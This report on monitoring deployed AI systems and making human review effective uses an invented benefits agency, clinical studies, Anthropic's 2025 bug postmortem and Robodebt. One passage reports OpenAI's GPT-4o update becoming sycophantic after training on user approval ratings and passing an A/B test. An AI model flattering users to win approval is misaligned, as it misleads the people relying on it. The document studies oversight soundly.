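The new kind of error occurs about 83 times a month, so raising the limit from 3 to 4 would let through about 190 more of these errors on average before the alarm. But a lower limit causes more false alarms, and an agency seldom has only one chart. If it ran 20 charts with a limit of 3, for different offices and groups of claimants, it would get a false alarm every three or four months, and staff might start to ignore the alarms. The agency has to weigh the work of investigating a false alarm against the harm from another few months of errors. That is the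 owner's decision, with advice from a statistician.

A CUSUM will also miss some problems. It depends on a correct baseline and on caseworkers recognising errors. A chart designed to detect a doubling of the error rate may take years to detect a much smaller rise. A single chart for all claims can also give no signal while the error rate rises among carers and falls among everyone else.

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the plan is after monitoring detects an anomaly, and asked who has the power to act. The College of Policing's *Guidance on the continuous monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) and evolving technologies* advises British police forces to appoint a product manager who watches for drift, and to set thresholds that trigger human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the ethics committee. It also advises them to retest at regular intervals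 even when no threshold has been crossed, and to watch for supplier upgrades.

At the hypothetical agency, the analyst who oversees the system has two working days after an alarm to rule out a data fault. Caseworkers then have ten days to check 300 more unflagged claims from the groups where errors appeared. The head of claims decides whether to restrict the system in the meantime. The chief risk officer receives the alarm at the same time as the head of claims, because the head of claims might otherwise wait for another month's figures.

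The College of Policing lists retraining as a response, but it is riskier than it sounds. If the agency retrains its system on the claims that caseworkers checked because of flags, the data will contain none of the new errors, which the system did not flag. The random sample would add about a dozen examples a year, probably too few to learn from.

### When acting on a warning spoils the evidence

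With some systems, nobody can find out the correct answer because people act on the prediction. A model flags a patient as likely to deteriorate, a doctor treats the patient, and the patient stays well. The hospital's records then show an alert but no deterioration, which looks just like a false alarm.

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, a model gives warnings for 100, of whom 60 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat them and prevent 30 of those 60 from deteriorating. Another 20 patients deteriorate without a warning.

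| Invented hospital | In the records | Without extra treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Warned patients who deteriorate | 30 | 60 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Precision | 30% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 75% |

When a model prompts treatment that prevents the outcome it predicted, the model appears less accurate, and more effective treatment makes this error larger. In one simulation in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026), the model raised the chance that a patient received treatment by 16 percentage points. Measured sensitivity was then about 40% below its true value and measured precision about 65% below, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on such figures might stop using a model that was saving lives.

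Ansari and colleagues propose a way to correct the measured precision. They estimate how much the model has changed the overall rate of bad outcomes, divide that change by the share of patients who received a warning, and subtract the result from the measured precision. At the invented hospital, the rate of deterioration fell from 8% to 5%, a change of −3 percentage points, and 10% of patients received a warning. Dividing −3% by 10% gives −30%, and subtracting that from the measured precision of 30% gives the true precision of 60%.

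A real hospital doesn't know the 8% figure and has to work it out from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. Working out how well the treatment works requires the untestable assumption that the hospital has accounted for everything that affects both who gets treated and how they fare. The correction did well in simulations, but the paper is a preprint and doesn't test the method in a working hospital.

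A more direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires current data on care without the model, partly because many hospitals, particularly in the UK, lack the systems to record how staff responded to the model's output. But if the model helps, the patients in the hold-out group lose that benefit. The invented agency doesn't face this problem, because it can check a random sample of unflagged claims without depriving anyone of a benefit.

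Feng and colleagues avoid withholding anything by monitoring only the patients who did not receive the extra treatment. Their version of the CUSUM tracks whether patients with a given predicted risk still have the outcome as often as they used to. It works if, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment, or if any bias from that decision stays constant. They tried it on records from a tool that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, and it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. But in their simulations, when clinicians trusted a model too much, few high-risk patients went untreated, so there was little left to monitor and a decline could take longer to detect.

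In the same study, a version of the nausea tool that the researchers kept retraining stayed accurate through the pandemic. But Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, found that retraining can also make a model perform worse. They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems to simulate what happens when staff act on a model's predictions. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured how far specificity fell. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome for whom the model correctly gives no warning.

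A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% if it was built after a kidney injury model had already begun to influence care. When both models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

These are simulations, and the wide ranges reflect different assumptions about how often staff follow a model and how well their treatment works. Hospitals rarely know either in advance. The two studies need not contradict each other, since retraining may help when conditions have changed and hurt when the model's own success has filled the records with high-risk patients who stayed well. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked everywhere, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff used a model. A hospital with two models also needs one person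 who knows about both, which is another use for an inventory.

The opposite error is more worrying, because a model's performance figures can look good while its use causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to give fewer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC stays stable or even improves.

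The paper proves that this can happen under simple conditions, where a hospital previously treated everybody or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. It does not estimate how often this happens in practice. It also proves that a model whose predicted risks match the actual ones both before and after deployment has changed nothing, and so was not useful for making decisions. If the aim is to prevent the predicted outcome by treating high-risk patients, some loss of measured accuracy is a good sign.

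Accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep a model that influences treatment. The hospital has to choose between measuring how well the model predicts what would happen without intervention and measuring whether patients do better because of the model. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that this choice determines which data and assumptions the hospital needs. If nobody knows whether predictions affect outcomes at all, *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test that the hospital can repeat by setting aside a batch of cases at regular intervals.

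### Systems whose answers vary

There is often no single correct answer to compare with the text a system writes, and the system may answer the same question differently each time. AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks with many steps, may also vary between runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Suppose the invented agency uses an agent to assemble the evidence for appeals, and the agent does this correctly 90% of the time. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection as before, the agency would need to check about 250 runs to detect a fall to 85%. If an expert needs two hours to check each run, the checks would take 500 hours. Participants in the NIST workshops singled out long agent tasks as expensive to monitor. Records of what an agent did may also be scattered over several systems, which makes it hard to work out where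 it went wrong.

Organisations can reduce the cost by having another AI model grade the outputs, although the workshops did not settle how best to combine this with human checks. The model could reasonably grade everything while people check a random sample of its grades, including the passes. The agency can also automate checks that need no judgement, such as whether every document the agent cites exists and belongs to the right claimant.

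Even a leading developer can have trouble detecting a fault in such a system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The bugs made the models' answers worse in August and September 2025, although the models had not changed.

The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a different purpose. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made this much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misrouted. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had a consistently bad experience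 while others saw nothing unusual.

Changes on 25 and 26 August led to two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into computer code. The other came from a fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips, and could exclude the most likely next word from a model's options. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause.

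Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It fixed the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, but the fix took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. It reversed the change behind the stray characters after eight days. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes of all the problems.

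The company's tests missed the decline that users were describing. The company gives several reasons, including that its evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may record a success. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, a conflict that came up at the NIST workshops too. Because the bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause.

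This is the company's own account, but it is unflattering and unusually detailed. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, since their reports had helped it find the bugs. A deployer that buys such a model has even less to go on, because it can't see the supplier's servers. But it can run a fixed set of questions every day and keep dated records of complaints and known changes side by side. Anthropic knew of the change on 29 August and saw complaints jump the same day, but did not immediately connect the two.

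## Staffing human review so that it catches errors

The invented agency's figures so far apply only if its caseworkers correctly judge every claim they check. If they recognised only 70% of the serious errors in the flagged claims, they would find 2,240 of the 3,200 and dismiss the other 960, which is more than the 800 the system misses. The agency would then catch 56% of all serious errors, although its system flags 80% of them.

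### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough expertise to recognise a wrong output, which at the agency means being able to decide the claim without the system. They also need time to read the file and evidence that doesn't come from the system. A caseworker who sees only an AI summary of a claimant's bank statements can check the flag against the summary but can't tell whether the summary is accurate.

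Authority to overrule the system is of little use to a caseworker who suffers for using it. If the agency counts claims closed per day, someone who spends 40 minutes showing that a flag is wrong looks slow. If they overrule a flag and the claim later turns out to contain an error, their name is on the record, but if they accept a wrong flag, people tend to blame the system. The agency can protect its caseworkers by judging both mistakes by the same standard and not counting time spent disputing flags against their targets.

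Hierarchy can also keep junior members of medical teams from sharing opinions and even facts, according to *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023). The paper draws mainly on existing literature about British healthcare and has little data on AI in use. But a new caseworker whose manager championed the AI system is in much the same position, and should be able to take doubts about it to the chief risk officer instead.

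*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns such conditions into questions an organisation can ask about each reviewer. Does the reviewer have the right information, can they pick out what matters in it, and do they interpret it correctly? Are they able and willing to act, and is there an action that would work in the time available? The last question is easy to forget. A caseworker may have the authority to reject a flag on a Friday, but this won't help the claimant much if the payment software locks the claim until Monday.

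### Checking single cases and watching for patterns

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar, defines human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Its framework separates the task from its oversight and divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

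One of the paper's examples is a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. It highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability that the patient has a bleed.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The radiologist reporting the scan | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators |
| What they examine | The scan, the tool's output, the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports | Audits, reports of harm, use outside the approved purpose |
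| When | During each case | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | At set intervals and after serious incidents |
| What they can do | Overrule the tool, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team | Retrain the tool, limit it to some patients, suspend it | Require retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

Suppose the tool starts to miss bleeds on images from a new scanner, and each of ten radiologists notices one such miss in a month. Each corrects the report, and each could reasonably think it was a one-off. Only someone who sees all ten corrections can tell that the scanner is the problem. To make that possible, the radiologists need to record their corrections in a form that can be counted, including which scanner produced the image. The hospital still needs radiologists to check each image, because a monthly review of corrections comes too late for today's patient.

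The same person can work in more than one layer, as when a radiologist corrects a report and tells the safety team about it. Gaube and colleagues include a template for recording who does what, and they filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other. The exercise shows that the template can reveal gaps on paper, but not that organisations using it make fewer mistakes.

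### How far people defer to a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as when a caseworker confirms a wrong flag. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, a caseworker might check the income that the system flagged but overlook a mistake about rent in the same claim.

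*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

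Training in AI does not seem to prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic accuracy was 14.0 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

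The comparison group in that trial received good advice, though, rather than none, so the 14 points combine the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Other research suggests that the harm of being misled is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below its level without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support software made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

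Other evidence suggests that reviewers can catch errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that suited their work, and where such experts did show the bias, it was much weaker. In the trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented facts. When a cardiologist oversaw the AI, these were usually caught and there were fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% may leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, since it relies on the cardiologists' own reports.

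Low motivation among crowd workers can't fully explain the bias, because the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were reading the kind of image they read at work. The error rate, the ten correct suggestions at the start and the absence of a real patient may all have affected the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The agency therefore can't apply a figure from the literature to its own caseworkers.

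Asking the caseworkers whether the AI improved their decisions would not settle the question either. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made diagnoses before and after using AI. The AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated it as more influential than the remaining students did, and they did not appear to reliably distinguish good influence from bad.

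### Explanations, first judgements and the effort of disagreeing

Explanations from the system can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments. "The declared income for March is lower than the payslip" is a useful explanation for a flag because a caseworker can check the payslip. "This claim resembles past errors" gives them nothing to check and might only make the flag sound more convincing.

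A long explanation can have the same weakness. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a language model often failed to improve physicians' diagnoses or made them worse, and that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 54 and a confidence interval from 7 to almost 7,000.

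Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt quick decisions to make people think. *Trusting the Tool* reports that these methods reduce over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with members of the US Military Academy and the general public, participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's advice. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are far lower than the mammogram readers' results might suggest, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Participants in both samples also rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. Judging first may therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice.

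Judging a claim before seeing the system's result is also difficult at the agency, because caseworkers know that the system has flagged every claim they receive. The agency could mix the random sample of 1,300 unflagged claims into the same queue without labelling them. A caseworker would then check each claim and record a view before seeing whether the system flagged it and why. This takes longer than starting from the flag, so the agency might reserve it for claims where a mistake would cost someone their income.

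Reviewers can also accept more errors when correcting them takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether participants had to correct an error after marking it, and whether good work earned a bonus. Participants who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect.

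A common office rule requires anyone who overrules the system to justify it in writing, which makes agreement the easier option. It would be better to ask caseworkers for one line of reasoning whether they agree with the system or overrule it.

Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age did, and that sceptics caught more errors. The finding is a weak basis for choosing staff, because the study did not assign attitudes at random and its participants were online workers. But it is a reason not to fill a review team with volunteers who like the system.

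### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that a rule requiring human review could do more harm than good if people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes. It examines 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and court cases. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

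Green first objects that people can't do what these policies require. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving staff real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and tend to override it in the wrong cases. Under the policies that call for meaningful input, reviewers should understand the algorithm and not depend on it, but Green finds little evidence that people manage this.

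His second objection is that a policy promising human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts responsibility away from those who sold or chose it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect. It said that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" and gave its workers' willingness to use their own discretion as the reason. Wisconsin's supreme court likewise accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on the condition that judges used discretion. Both institutions relied on people to catch errors and assumed that they could.

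Gaube and colleagues concede much of this. They cite Green when they warn that overseers can create an illusion of control, and add that organisations may scapegoat them when something goes wrong. But they argue that oversight can work if the organisation provides the conditions for it, and that it should not depend on one person checking one output. A systemic layer of oversight could catch a bias in the child-neglect tool that no individual worker would see. Morgan and colleagues' point about teams also supports this argument, because an experiment on people working alone may underestimate a group that discusses its cases. However, it may also overestimate a group whose junior members keep quiet.

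The later evidence on experts also weakens Green's first objection somewhat, since some experts do catch errors in their own field. It doesn't affect his second, because an agency that has never measured what its reviewers catch has no right to cite them as a reason to trust the system, even if they are good. But removing the reviewers would not help claimants, because the same flawed system would then decide alone. The agency should instead have to justify the system on its own merits and produce evidence for any protection it claims the reviewers add.

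### How many reviewers the work needs

Reviewing 10,000 flagged claims a year at 20 minutes each takes 3,333 hours. A full-time caseworker also takes leave, trains, attends meetings and writes letters, so the agency counts on 1,200 hours of review a year from each. It therefore needs about 2.8 full-time caseworkers.

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 20 \text{ minutes}}{60 \times 1{,}200 \text{ hours}} \approx 2.8$$

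This total leaves out the 1,300 unflagged claims in the random sample. If these also take 20 minutes each, the total rises to 3,767 hours, or 3.1 reviewers. If the agency employs three reviewers and one is away for a year without a replacement, the other two have 2,400 hours, which is about 14 minutes for each flagged claim if they skip the sample.

If the number of flags doubles to 20,000 and the agency still has 3,333 hours for review, each claim gets 10 minutes. A person still reviews every flag, as the policy requires, but the time for each review has halved without anyone deciding that it should, and the monthly report may not show the change. Ten minutes might be enough for simple claims, and *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous. But the agency should find out whether the shorter check is adequate before relying on it.

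In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague usually reviews before the company merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their early 2025 level. The total number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many to review.

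| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

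It is much weaker evidence that review still worked. The merge rate shows how often reviewers let code through, and it would stay high even if they stopped reading the code. Reversals count only the faulty changes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The results would look the same if AI reviewers had caught what people used to catch, if people had never caught much, or if the faults had yet to surface. The company also adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending on them, so other companies' experience may differ.

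Reviewers there did not seem to approve AI-written code more readily than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to merge once review had begun. This suggests that review became less thorough because of reviewers' overall workload.

Evidence on human review of AI-written code in public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across projects from 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote together with AI closed without an explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also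 take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which such code needed 11.8% more rounds.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

The company could have learned more by planting known faults in the code and counting how many its reviewers found. The invented agency can do the same with claims. Experienced staff write 100 fake claims, each with one serious error, and add them to the queue over several months. Caseworkers catch 70 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval for their detection rate of about 60% to 78% (Wilson method).

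Multiplying by the system's sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate that the agency catches about 56% of all serious errors, plausibly between 48% and 63%. This assumes the made-up errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If staff copy them from errors that caseworkers found in the past, the test will be too easy because it leaves out the errors caseworkers have always missed. Staff should also copy some from errors that appeals and audits uncovered.

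The agency also needs test claims without errors, because a caseworker who treats every flag as correct would catch all 100 inserted errors while wrongly accusing thousands of people. Adding 100 error-free claims brings the test to about 67 hours of review.

Caseworkers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which claims are part of them. Someone has to remove the test claims before they trigger a payment or a letter. The agency shouldn't use the results to rank individuals, because the samples are too small. With three caseworkers, each sees about 33 of the errors, and the catch rate of someone who catches 23 has an interval of roughly 53% to 83%. Looking at which errors all three missed is more useful.

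The override rate, or the share of flags that caseworkers reject, is easier to track but can't replace such a test. Perfect reviewers would reject the 6,800 wrong flags, which are 68% of all flags. The three teams below have exactly that rate.

| Invented agency, 10,000 flags | Perfect reviewers | Overworked reviewers | Reviewers who guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags rejected | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Real errors found, out of 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,240 | 1,024 |
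| Correct claims treated as errors | 0 | 960 | 2,176 |

All three teams would also report 32% precision for the system, because the agency calculates precision from the caseworkers' own decisions. So a steady 32%, though easy for the claims department to track, doesn't prove that the caseworkers are paying attention. A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating, as is one caseworker whose rate differs greatly from the others'. But the agency can't determine from the rate alone whose decisions are right.

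### Choosing which cases to review

When the number of flags doubles, the agency doesn't have to give every flagged claim 10 minutes. Suppose the number of claims has doubled too, so that 6,400 of the 20,000 flags are correct. Caseworkers catch 70% of errors in 20 minutes and 50% in 10. If the agency ranks the flags by the system's risk score, the top half contains 75% of the real errors.

| Method | Reviewers | Claims checked | Minutes each | Errors found |
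|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check all, quickly | 2.8 | 20,000 | 10 | 3,200 |
| Check a random half | 2.8 | 10,000 | 20 | 2,240 |
| Check the top half by risk | 2.8 | 10,000 | 20 | 3,360 |
| Check all, with more staff | 5.6 | 20,000 | 20 | 4,480 |

Ranking by risk narrowly beats the quick check here, but only because caseworkers catch just 50% of errors in 10 minutes. If they caught more than 52.5%, checking everything would be better. The agency can measure the catch rate by running the inserted-error test at both speeds.

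Like flagging, ranking misses claims that the system scores too low, because nobody opens them. The agency should therefore also review a small random sample of the lower-ranked flags. Sampling alone suits work such as routine letters, where a single mistake does little harm and the organisation can correct it later. A person should check every output that could take away someone's income before the agency acts on it. If the agency can't afford that, it should pay the unchecked claims as normal, so that an unexamined flag doesn't affect the claimant.

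The agency could also have a second AI system assist the caseworkers, either by checking claims itself or by choosing which ones they see first. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which tested an AI grader of answers to patients' questions about surgery, suggests that such tools can help prioritise cases for human review. It also warns that when one AI system evaluates another, their errors may be correlated.

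The benefit of adding a second system depends heavily on whether it misses the same errors as the caseworkers. Suppose each misses 30% of the 3,200 real errors in the original 10,000 flags. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%, or 288 errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, the number is still 960, and the second system has increased confidence without catching anything more. Their misses could easily share a cause. For example, if the second system writes a summary that leaves out a document, a caseworker who reads only the summary will miss whatever the document would have revealed.

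The agency can use the 100 inserted errors to measure how much the misses overlap. It runs them through the second system separately and compares the results with the caseworkers'. If the caseworkers and the system each miss 30 errors, and 20 of those are the same, together they catch 80, not the 91 expected if their misses were unrelated. Adding the system would then raise detection from 70% to 80%, as long as the caseworkers check just as carefully when they know that it has already passed a claim. To find out whether they do, the agency has to repeat the test with new errors and let the caseworkers see the second system's verdict.

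## Giving critics the power to change decisions

The head of payments at the invented agency still withholds payment on every flagged claim. Even if caseworkers judged all 10,000 flagged claims correctly, 6,800 people a year would wait for money the agency owes them, because the wait starts before a caseworker opens the file.

A reviewer checks whether an output is right, while someone who challenges the system asks whether the agency should use it in this way, or at all. In this case, they would ask whether a flag that is wrong 68% of the time is a good enough reason to interrupt somebody's income. Caseworkers may well notice the problem first, but they can't resolve it by rejecting flags one at a time.

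### Expertise, independence and standing

US bank supervisors' term "effective challenge" comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance, better known by its Federal Reserve reference number, SR 11-7, defines effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

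The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced its 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. It calls for critics with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. The 2011 guidance referred to "incentives" rather than independence, which was arguably better because a critic in a separate department may still have reasons to keep quiet. It therefore covered pay and workplace culture as well as reporting lines.

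At the invented agency, a challenge to the held payments could fail if any one of these conditions were missing. Suppose a lawyer asks whether the system is accurate enough to justify holding back money, and the claims department replies that it is right about 96.2% of claims. A lawyer without the expertise to ask about precision rather than accuracy might accept this answer.

The analyst who runs the system day to day knows about precision, but she isn't independent. The head of claims writes her appraisal, and the system helps the department meet its targets. The delays are a serious burden on claimants but not on the department. The 2011 guidance warns that people who use a model are less likely to question results that favour them, and tend to examine only the parts that affect their own figures.

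A consultant with both expertise and independence might recommend paying flagged claims as normal until a caseworker confirms an error, only for the management committee to "note" the report and move on. The consultant's lack of standing is probably the hardest failure to spot, because the agency has a critical report to show an auditor. A useful test from the 2011 guidance is whether the bank can point to occasions when it changed a model, or its use of one, because of what validators found.

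### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

OpenAI's expert testers also lacked standing before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. They had the expertise to notice that something was off, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone pressured them to keep quiet. But the company had no rule that gave their doubts any particular weight against good test results and a favourable A/B test.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed its changes together had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. The A/B test then measured, in effect, whether users liked the result. A model trained partly to please people will tend to do well on such a test, even if it pleases them through flattery.

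A tester with the power to delay the launch could have asked for one more test, but nobody was entitled to insist on one. For example, OpenAI could have written a few hundred conversations in which the user is mistaken or distressed, and counted how often the old and new models agreed with the user. This would have turned a vague feeling into a number that managers could compare with their other numbers. The test might have taken some days and might still have missed the problem.

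OpenAI later promised to let such concerns block a launch, which meets the missing condition on paper. The promise would be more convincing if the company also named who may invoke it when a launch date is close.

### The objections to Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged a year's income, and anyone who had worked irregular hours could see without subtle testing why that would give wrong answers. The royal commission's July 2023 report documented objections made before the scheme began.

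| When | Objection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not appear to fit the law | Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 from a proposal that left the advice out |
| 2017 | A compliance officer wrote to the head of the department about wrong debts | Officials replied, and the scheme continued |
| 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, found that debts had no legal basis | The department did not appeal and went on averaging |
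| August 2018 | An outside law firm sent draft advice that the method was unlawful | Officials left the advice as a draft |
| November 2019 | A test case reached a federal court | The government conceded that the debt was unlawful |

The critics had plenty of expertise and the tribunal was independent of the department, but neither had authority over the scheme as a whole. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not published and did not bind the department in other cases. The department avoided a more public ruling on appeal by accepting each loss.

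Criticism also did not always go to someone independent of the scheme. Staff had to take their complaints to managers responsible for delivering the scheme and its promised savings. The officials who received the law firm's advice could decide whether it became final, so they never had to respond to it.

The commission knew by then which objections had been right. A large department also receives many mistaken objections, and it can't stop a programme for each one. But when a lawyer doubted that the scheme was legal, the department could have required someone outside the scheme to answer that doubt before it sent another debt notice.

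### Weaker guidance for US banks

SR 26-2 keeps the idea of effective challenge but puts less pressure on banks to follow it. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

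The 2011 document was also issued as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes that finding. According to Orrick, industry feedback indicated that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than its writers intended, especially at community banks. The American Bankers Association had asked for an update in October 2025, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025).

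The new guidance drops much of the detail that made challenge effective. The 2011 version discussed separate reporting lines, pay, and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. The new version states that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how a bank organises its risk function. That is true but incomplete, and the 2011 version itself said that independence was not an end in itself. But an outsider can check in an afternoon whom the validators report to, while judging the rigour of their work takes an expert much longer.

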